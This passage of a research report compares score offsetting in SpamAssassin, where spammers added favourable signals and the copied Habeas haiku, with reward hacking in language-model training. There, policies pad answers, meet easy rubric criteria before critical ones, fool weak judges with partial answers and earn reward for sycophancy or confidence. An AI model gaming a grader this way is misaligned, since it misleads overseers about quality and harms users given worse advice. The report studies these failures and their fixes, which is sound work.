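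A spammer doesn't need to know much about the recipient. Guillion and Graham-Cumming looked at the word databases of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50% and 80% of very common English words counted as evidence of legitimate mail. From this, without counting delivered mail, they inferred that adding a randomly chosen common word would get spam through at about that rate. Users said POPFile normally missed less than 1% of spam. To counter this, they proposed ignoring more common words, ignoring words with nearly neutral ratings, or limiting how many times a word can count in one message.

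### SpamAssassin's favourable rules

These experiments used simulated attacks, but real spammers soon tried something similar on SpamAssassin. Version 2.50, released in early 2003, had dozens of rules that took points off for signs of legitimate mail. The SpamAssassin bug report *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003) lists many that took off between 5 and 6.6 points, each enough to offset the spam signs that would bring a message to the threshold. They included quoted text from an earlier message, a PGP signature block, and headers naming mail programs such as Mozilla and Pine. In one configuration, the statistical word filter took off 6.4 points for a spam probability of about 10%, but added only 4.1 for about 90%.

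The imbalance came partly from limits that the project's developers had set. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of scores by repeated variation and selection, chose the values within those limits. The program multiplied the usual limit of 3 points by 2.2 for strong signs of legitimate mail, giving a maximum of 6.6, but only by 1.5 for strong signs of spam, giving a maximum of 4.5. The algorithm did well on stored mail with these limits, but nobody had written that mail to exploit the new scores.

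The person who filed the report warned in March 2003 that such large reductions would tempt spammers. One suggested remedy was to use a larger number of favourable rules, each worth fewer points, so that no single sign could get a message through. By May, users were reporting that spammers were exploiting the rules. One found spam with scores below zero and traced the low scores mainly to headers that made the messages look like replies or mail from Microsoft Exchange. In SpamAssassin's *Spam not detected with USER_AGENT_MOZILLA_UA and USER_AGENT_PINE* (2003), another user reported spam that carried signs of two different mail programs.

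A sample message in SpamAssassin's bug tracker scored −14.6, far below the spam threshold of 5.0, even though the word filter had rated it as very likely spam. Its headers named two email programs, Outlook Express and Mozilla, and it also matched the rule for a third, Pine. The rules for Mozilla, Pine and references to earlier messages would together have subtracted about 18 points with the scores from version 2.50. SpamAssassin also used the message as an example of legitimate mail when it trained its word filter, so each spam message that got through this way could make the filter less accurate.

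For version 2.54 the developers recalculated the scores and planned to let ordinary favourable rules subtract at most 3 points. They also added a rule that penalised messages claiming to come from too many mail programs. On 158 difficult spam messages that earlier 2.5 versions had missed, the average score rose from 4.47 to 5.54, and the number with scores below zero fell from 13 to none. SpamAssassin's records show worse results on one developer's stored mail, where the filter missed 1,605 of about 12,000 spam messages instead of 1,482 and flagged five legitimate messages instead of four. But that mail was six weeks old, and a defence against a new attack can look less effective than it is when tested on mail from before the attack became common.

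### What version 2.60 kept

The developers had a more drastic plan for version 2.60, to "drop anything remotely forgeable". One of them argued that a forgeable rule with a small score would do little good and that people would still complain about it. Another thought that favourable tests were "pretty much impossible as long as we are so popular".

Findlay (2003), one of the developers, wrote in June that only three kinds of favourable rule would remain: the ratings from the trained word filter, membership of Bonded Sender (a programme in which bulk senders put up money as a guarantee of good behaviour), and a mark from the company Habeas. The changelog from Debian, a Linux distribution that packaged an early version of 2.60 that month, goes further than this and lists all negative tests as removed. It includes advice to raise thresholds, because legitimate mail no longer had those tests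 to lower its score.

SpamAssassin's official summary of changes in 2.60 doesn't mention this, though it covers topics from blacklists to HTML parsing. Other records suggest that the release largely followed Findlay's plan. According to the change log from SpamAssassin (2003), a developer made sure in September 2003, shortly before the release, that even the word filter's ratings just below 50% kept a negative score, which was a thousandth of a point below zero. The release also kept the Habeas mark, which was worth 8 points.

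### The poem that was worth eight points

Habeas owned the copyright in a haiku and licensed it to senders who promised not to send spam. The senders put the haiku in their mail headers, and filters could treat it as a sign of legitimate mail. Nothing technical prevented spammers from copying it, but *Check this X-header out* (Skoll, 2004) explains that Habeas could sue those who did. If a filter marked messages as spam at 5.0 points and subtracted 8.0 for the haiku, a message containing it could collect almost 13 points for signs of spam and still pass.

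Spammers were copying the Habeas haiku on a noticeable scale by January 2004. In *Habeas* (2004), the developer of SpamSieve, a mail filter for the Mac, recommended that all users switch off the option to trust it. In *SA rules adjustment*, posted to a mailing list for the Evolution mail program, guenther proposed setting the haiku's score to zero and keeping it out of the word filter's training. He bet that spammers were reading SpamAssassin's mailing lists. Skoll had set the score to zero by March, calling the haiku a nice idea that spammers abused.

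SpamAssassin was slower to drop the haiku rule. In January 2004 the project even changed the rule to recognise the haiku when its lines were out of order, according to the release news that accompanies Van Dinter (2004), in *Version 2.63 released!*. In the 3.0 series, according to SpamAssassin's published list of tests, a message gets the 8 points off only if it carries the mark and its sender is on Habeas's list of users. If the sender is on the list of infringers instead, the message gets 16 points added. Both tests need a network lookup and score zero in installations that don't make one. By version 3.0.5, SpamAssassin's rule file assigned no points to the haiku alone, though it included an optional example that combined the haiku with the absence of several spam signs.

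Checking a list stops strangers from copying the mark, but senders on the list can still send spam. In SpamAssassin's *HABEAS_ACCREDITED_SOI gets -4.3, but habeas accredits spammers* (2008), a user complained about a message from an accredited sender that falsely claimed the recipient had signed up for it. The word filter had given the message the highest spam rating and its link was on a blacklist, but Habeas's accreditation lowered its score by 4.3 points, from 7.2 to 2.9. The default threshold of 5.0 would have caught it without the accreditation. This user caught it anyway, but only because of an unusually strict threshold of 1.0.

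## How does a model in training exploit a summed reward?

Spammers found favourable signals by guessing, sending test messages and reading SpamAssassin's published scores. A language model can learn to exploit a summed reward without deliberately searching for such signals, because training reinforces whatever gets a high reward, and an answer can get a high total from minor criteria alone.

### Where rewards are sums

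Rubric rewards are the plainest case. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and the summed version of the reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight puts every reward on a scale from 0 to 1, however long the rubric. A criterion labelled "Essential" has a weight of 1.0, an "Important" one 0.7 and an "Optional" one 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns these points by avoiding the mistake.

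Developers also add up rewards for separate objectives, such as being correct, keeping to a length limit and following a format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes simple addition as the usual approach. Some systems also add up scores for individual steps in a chain of reasoning.

A third kind of reward comes from a model trained on human choices between pairs of answers. This reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The reward is therefore a weighted sum, but nobody chose what the numbers represent, and each one can depend on the text in complicated ways. Adding a sentence to an answer may change thousands of these numbers at once, so a sentence doesn't have a fixed value the way a rubric criterion does.

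### Why easy criteria come first

Meeting a criterion in a weighted sum adds a fixed amount of reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. If some amount of training raises the probability of meeting criterion i by Δpᵢ, the expected reward rises by wᵢΔpᵢ/W, where wᵢ is the criterion's weight and W is the total weight of the rubric. When two criteria have the same weight, the policy therefore gains more reward per unit of training from the one that is easier to learn.

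Suppose a user asks about sudden weakness in one arm, which can be a sign of a stroke. An invented rubric for this question, with the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, might have one critical criterion and four easy ones:

| Criterion | Weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 1.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Lists other warning signs | 0.7 | 50% | 100% |
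| Says to note when the weakness began | 0.7 | 30% | 100% |
| Suggests what to take to the hospital | 0.3 | 10% | 100% |
| Recommends a follow-up appointment | 0.3 | 20% | 100% |
| Expected reward | | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The reward more than doubles, although the policy is no better at recognising the emergency. If the policy stopped recommending emergency care, it would still earn 0.67, while a one-line answer that only told the user to call an ambulance would earn 0.33.

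A policy earns the maximum reward only by meeting every criterion, including the critical one. In principle, a policy that already meets the easy criteria can increase its reward only by learning to meet the critical one, which is harder. Summing the reward affects the order in which the policy learns the criteria. This order matters because training ends after a fixed number of steps, and because adding easy material can make an answer worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

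The training method can strengthen this effect. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the answers that scored above average more likely. A criterion affects this comparison only if some answers in the group meet it and others don't. With eight answers per prompt, that happens in over 99% of groups for a criterion the policy meets half the time, but in only about 15% for one it meets 2% of the time. The policy therefore rarely gets a chance to learn the rarely met criterion, whatever its weight.

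A total also doesn't show which objectives contributed to it. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this problem to policies settling on the easy objectives. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO loses still more information when it normalises the totals. In a group of two answers with two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 normalise to the same values as totals of 0 and 2. If one answer is neither correct nor short, the other is reinforced no more for being both than for being short alone.

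Developers can check for bad incentives before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how edits to an untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases changed the summed reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. For comparison, paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point. A policy could therefore drop the most important recommendation, name one more item, and still increase its reward.

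### Short answers before correct ones

Liu and colleagues observed this order of learning when they trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, but with ordinary GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1%.

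Part of that fall may be an ordinary trade-off, since some hard problems need long solutions and the designers asked for short ones. Accuracy also rose on three of the four other benchmarks. Stronger evidence comes from a test on a larger model, in which Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1.0 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers moved by less than half a percentage point, and it clearly rose only when the weight reached 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two objectives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so the division cancels the weight on length.

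Format rewards can have a similar effect. *COPO* (2025) describes policies that quickly learn to produce the required format and neglect their reasoning. When all the answers in a group have the right format but the wrong result, they earn the same reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a summed reward improved a search agent's use of sources and lowered its costs, but its share of exactly correct answers fell.

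### When the judge gives credit by mistake

When a rubric determines the reward, a policy can gain points either by meeting the criteria or by getting the judge to accept answers that don't meet them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) aimed to distinguish these two sources of reward. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the normalised sum given above.

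Each subject had one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference and took no part in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and the strong judge on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy on 300 held-out prompts. They picked out the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous test, and calculated an exploitation rate:

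exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria and prompts. N is 1 if the training judge has newly accepted the criterion, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. A rate of 65% means that 65% of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. The measure is conservative because J is 0 if even one panel model accepts the criterion.

| Subject and training judge | Exploitation rate |
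|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A rising exploitation rate would not be convincing alone, because a judge that makes random mistakes will accept some unmet criteria at every test, and these make up a larger share of new credits once the policy stops improving. But the weak judge's rewards kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, which random mistakes would not produce. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, also stopped improving under the weak judge. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while under the strong judge it ended at 0.316. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical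 run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

In 36% of the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In 35%, the answer only implied the required point or stated it without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the answer gave only a related idea or mentioned the general topic. The grading instructions required the judge to reject an answer that met only part of a criterion, so a misunderstanding of the rules does not explain the partial credit. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

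Running three large models on every criterion takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that takes less. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, although nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

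### When the answer meets the rubric and is still worse

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare its answers with those of the base model it started from. With the rubric in front of them, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the base model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy had gained and lost:

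| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics, using a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the total weight. They covered specific facts, lists of symptoms, disclaimers and matters of style. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other undesirable content, made up only 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric author can list the facts an answer should include but can't list every way it might mislead or ramble.

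With such a rubric, adding content usually raises the policy's expected reward. A new paragraph may meet another presence-based criterion, and it can lose points only if it breaks one of the few absence-based ones. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

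The details also fit the prediction that easy criteria improve first. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements made up almost half of the rubric's weight but rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims and more incorrect ones. The proportion of incorrect claims was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met, which suggests that these answers had more errors mainly because they said more.

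### Wrong verdicts and missing terms

A fooled judge and an incomplete rubric cause different errors in the formula. If a criterion requires a drug's name and dose, and the judge accepts an answer with only the name, that criterion's c is 1 when it should be 0. If the answer gives the right drug and dose but buries them under four pages of general advice, every c can be correct and the reward can still be too high, because no term in the sum penalizes burying them.

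Better judging fixes only wrong verdicts, but wrong verdicts caused a large part of the damage in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even the best of these policies, from the science run with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model when judges compared their responses without a rubric.

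The evidence that missing penalties explain the rest is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the rubrics and train again, and they ran each configuration only once. They also told the judges without a rubric to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it makes those judges more likely to decide against long answers. When they compared the same two models on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria have 22.5% of the weight, the reversal was weaker. On 33% of prompts, the majority with the rubric chose the trained policy while the majority without it chose the base model, compared with 70% in the earlier comparison (ties excluded). This fits their account, though the HealthBench prompts and rubrics differ in other ways too.

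A missing penalty is a slightly different problem from offsetting, because a fault that doesn't lower the reward leaves no loss to offset.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same kind of reversal but attributes more of it to offsetting. In its main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training. Its score on a separate set of criteria, in which physicians had described the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change the second score, but changing only how the same criteria were combined recovered part of the loss.

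Neither explanation means that summed rubrics are bad everywhere. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both preferred the trained one in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed about science. The untrained medical model also had faults, since its cautious answers left out most of what the HealthBench criteria required. *Rubrics as Rewards* also reports gains from rubric training on multiple-choice science questions, where a longer answer can't earn extra points. Summed rubrics seem most dangerous when one decision matters far more than the rest of the answer.

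### Length, format and tone in learned reward models

Preference-trained reward models have no list of criteria to inspect, so researchers look for their biases by changing one property of an answer at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of four reward models with those of people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the one with lists in 89.5%. The strong preference for lists is not necessarily a mistake, because people preferred them too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with it on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness and more than half of those testing jargon.

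The reward models' preferences may come partly from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from that data, people chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had them. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have amplified.

Reward models no longer always favour longer answers, however. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using wrong answers and both short and long correct ones. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Training against one of these newer models would give a policy an incentive to cut explanations instead of padding them.

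All five reward models also favoured a confident tone. Among wrong answers, they preferred direct ones to those that began by expressing doubt. When the correct answer was the hesitant one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from the last layer's inputs, so these biases behave roughly like separate signals with their own weights. The same method worked much less well on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

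Sycophancy can earn reward even when the designers want to discourage it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test of public reward models on questions that contained a misconception. For a significant share of the questions, the models gave higher average scores to answers that went along with the misconception than to answers that corrected it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward that is a weighted sum of rubric features, so the weight on each feature is visible. The weights were fitted to the choices a language model made between answers when applying the principles Anthropic has published for its model Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive.

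Removing one source of easy reward may also push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a learned reward and subtracted points for every token. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. The model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They repeated the training four times at each setting, so the penalty very probably caused the change. However, they tested it with only one policy and one reward model.

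## Do rules about combinations of signals stop the offsetting?

In a weighted sum, a signal's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the input. A meta-rule changes this by adjusting the score when several signals occur in a particular combination. How well the rule stops offsetting depends largely on whether its result goes back into the sum, where other signals can cancel it.

### Meta-rules in a spam filter

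Apache SpamAssassin lets administrators define a meta-rule as a Boolean expression made of other tests. One example in its manual matches when test 1 matches and neither test 2 nor test 3 does. Meta-rules can also use arithmetic. A test normally counts as 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, so a meta-rule can require, for instance, at least two of three signs of spam. Each meta-rule has its own score, which SpamAssassin adds to the total as it would for any other test.

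If a meta-rule adds 1.0 point when "Dear Friend" and replica watches occur together, the padded advert from the start of this report scores 5.452 instead of 4.452. Its sender then needs further favourable signals worth more than 0.452 to get it through. A veto on the same combination would flag the advert whatever its sender added.

A meta-rule can have the same effect as a veto if favourable signals are scarce. In the earlier example, the message had a margin of 2.0 and the sender could subtract at most 2.5 points. A meta-rule worth 0.5 would raise the margin to 2.5, and the message could no longer pass. A meta-rule therefore acts as a veto if the margin, including the meta-rule's score, is at least as large as the most the sender can subtract.

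A meta-rule can also target the padding. For example, it can add 1.9 points when a message advertises watches and the word filter rates the message as almost certainly legitimate, which restores the 1.9 points the padding removed. But this rule covers only one pair of signals. If the sender finds another favourable signal, the administrator needs another rule.

Administrators can also stop the parts of a combination from scoring separately by giving those tests names that begin with two underscores. Only the full combination then adds points. This spares an honest letter that begins "Dear Friend", but it also lets the watch seller avoid points for both the greeting and the watches just by deleting the greeting.

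Offsetting can even happen inside a meta-rule. Another example in the manual matches when 3 × test 1 − 2 × test 2 is greater than zero. If both tests match once, the result is 1 and the rule matches. If the administrator has set test 2 to count repeated matches, a second match lowers the result to −1 and the rule no longer matches.

A veto avoids these problems but loses the tolerance for error that makes sums attractive. The veto in the example would also block a collector who writes "Dear Friend" and asks how to recognise replica watches, even if the rest of the message looked genuine.

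### Vetoes in rubric rewards

Rubric writers often regard some criteria as vetoes. *Rubrics as Rewards* tells the language model that writes its rubrics to label a criterion "Essential" if its "omission invalidates the response". But in the summed reward, an answer that omits something essential only loses some points.

Some newer methods enforce such requirements. *CARE* (2026) adds constraints to a rubric to block reward hacking and multiplies the summed reward by the verdict on each one:

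reward = summed reward × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

Each s is 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation makes the whole reward zero. *CARE* cites Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) as an earlier method with such a veto. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about images, withdraws credit for the final answer and all positive criteria if the judge confirms a mistake that the rubric lists as a pitfall.

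Adding a veto to the stroke rubric from the previous section changes the incentive. The veto makes the reward zero whenever an answer doesn't tell the user to get emergency care. If the policy meets each criterion independently, the expected reward before training is 0.35 with the sum and 0.22 with the veto.

| Improvement in the policy | Gain with the sum | Gain with the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four easy criteria every time | 0.45 | 0.18 |
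| Always tells the user to get emergency care | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With the veto, meeting the easy criteria adds reward only in answers that also meet the critical one, giving the emergency advice. The policy therefore gains more from learning to give that advice than from learning to meet all the easy criteria.

Giving zero to any answer that fails the critical criterion works less well if the policy's answers almost never meet it. In most sets of eight answers, all eight would then score zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt, not even how to meet the easy criteria.

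A veto also raises the value of fooling the judge about one criterion. In the stroke rubric, a mistaken pass on the emergency advice is worth 0.33 under the sum but can be worth the entire reward under the veto. The veto in *CARE* works only against hacks that the constraints describe and the judge recognises, although the paper says it makes hacking "categorically unprofitable". Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept answers that only partly meet a criterion.

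### Groups of criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a milder rule called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In medical triage, these are ruling out dangerous conditions, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

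Gₖ = product of qᵢ over all criteria i in group k

Wₖ = sum of |wᵢ| over the same criteria

reward = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + W_KG_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. When a criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, complying means not having the fault.

In a group, the rate at which a criterion adds reward is no longer fixed but depends on the other criteria. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability pᵢ, the rate is

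∂E[reward]/∂pᵢ = Wₖ / (W₁ + … + W_K) × product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in group k

Suppose the three heaviest criteria in the stroke rubric form a group that scores only when all three are met and has 2.4 of the total weight of 3.0. Before training, the policy lists other warning signs in 50% of answers and says to note the time in 30%. Adding the emergency advice then raises the expected reward by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, compared with 0.33 in the plain sum. Once the policy always meets the two easier criteria, the gain under grouping rises to 0.8. Grouping weakens the incentive to learn the critical criterion at first and strengthens it later.

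A group of criteria can enforce only what those criteria mention, so an answer can recommend a needless high-risk test or bury urgent advice under other material and still pass if no criterion forbids it. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains.

In practice, the judge assesses each group of criteria as a whole rather than giving separate verdicts that are then multiplied. ProRubric rewrites each group as a short description ending in its failure clause, and the judge gives the description a single yes or no. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests a simpler version that keeps the original wording and tells the judge that all the criteria in a group must hold.

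### What the groups reward before training

The paper's edits to an untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases show how these incentives differ from those of the sum. The numbers are changes in reward, in points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
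| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removes the reward for naming items, and ProRubric penalizes a needless test. But grouping with the original wording doesn't increase the penalty for deleting the most important recommendation, and even ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points for it. The likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already fail the group that contains the recommendation, so they have no points from that group to lose. ProRubric also rewards partly met criteria slightly more than the sum does, even though its groups are meant to require that criteria be fully met.

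### What the groups achieve in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained its 4-billion-parameter model three times with each reward and used another language model to score the results. The paper calls the score on HealthBench's own criteria "coverage" and the score on the physicians' separate criteria "appropriateness".

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
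| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by training on the sum. The result varied between runs, but the worst grouped run (31.9) scored higher than the best run trained on the sum (28.4). Grouping also increased coverage.

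Changing the weights, like shortening the answers, made almost no difference. The new weights tripled the importance of critical criteria and removed points for formatting and duplicates, but the reward was still the sum of a separate score for each criterion.

The advantage of rewriting the groups is less certain than the advantage of grouping. When a different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored appropriateness, the policy trained on the sum got 14.4, ProRubric got 20.3 and groups with the original wording got 22.4. Removing the failure clauses also lowered ProRubric's score by only 2.3 points on the main judge's scale. However, that test removed only explicit failure sentences, and other wording with a similar meaning may have remained.

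How well grouping works also depends on the subject. In science, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points on a separate scale. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, but no version that kept the original wording recovered more than 3.2. Science criteria often ask for a full derivation, and the paper suggests that a judge can't reliably check several such criteria at once unless someone first rewrites them as a coherent whole. In dialogue, keeping the original wording worked about as well as ProRubric.

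### Is strictness what helps?

Three other rewards make it doubtful that the improvement comes from a strict "and":

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score for the whole original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with all criteria in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Asking the judge for one overall score from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric, without groups, failure clauses or rewriting. Awarding each group between 0 and 3 points instead of all or nothing also made little difference, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. None of the successful rewards scores a criterion alone and adds it to the total.

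A judge that reads the whole checklist can detect that an answer has missed the point, even if no rule sets a penalty for that. But people can no longer see which criteria produced the score. A reward with only one strict group gives the policy less to learn from, because in about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, all eight received the same reward. That may explain its lower coverage.

The content of the rubric matters too. When the researchers added one criterion to the plain sum, for addressing the question, staying in scope and suiting the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. The same addition raised ProRubric to 43.1 and the overall score to 44.1. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria cause much of the harm, but the test favors the addition because the new criterion covers nearly the same qualities as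 the physicians' criteria.

### Groups can still offset each other

ProRubric prevents compensation inside a group, but it still adds the groups together. One of the paper's examples is a question from a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 |
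| Describing the expected tests | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%, from the other three groups. Explaining the causes carries twice the weight of recognising the emergency because each group's weight comes from the weights of its original criteria, not because anyone judged it twice as important.

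The emergency group also fails if an answer doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but omits this gets no credit for the referral. If designers group minor requirements with a critical one, a nearly correct answer can get the same reward as a dangerous one.

Adding material also still raises the score under ProRubric. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 from the untrained model and 11,700 from the model trained with the sum. Grouping slowed the decline in appropriateness but did not stop it. When the researchers retrained the models and tested them every 50 steps, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was 50.3 after 50 steps and ended at 35.3.

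The policy did much better when the researchers combined ProRubric with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's answers drift from those of the untrained model. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum with the same penalty. A stronger penalty brought both policies close to the untrained model, with little gain in coverage.

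It is unclear whether ProRubric makes medical answers better than no training at all. It scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness but higher on coverage. Of two judges given no rubric, one preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of the pairs where it had a clear preference, and the other preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

Another option is to train the model to imitate answers that had scored well on rubrics, rather than use the rubric as a reward. This gave an appropriateness score of 66.3, above the untrained model, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, performance was weaker elsewhere, including a 5.1-point fall on a difficult science benchmark where ProRubric gained 2.8.

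### Discounting a criterion when its prerequisite fails

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but some criteria make sense only if the answer meets another one first. Advice on what to take to the hospital has little value if the answer never tells the user to go there. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GEAR, a method that reduces the credit for such a criterion when the answer doesn't meet its prerequisite.

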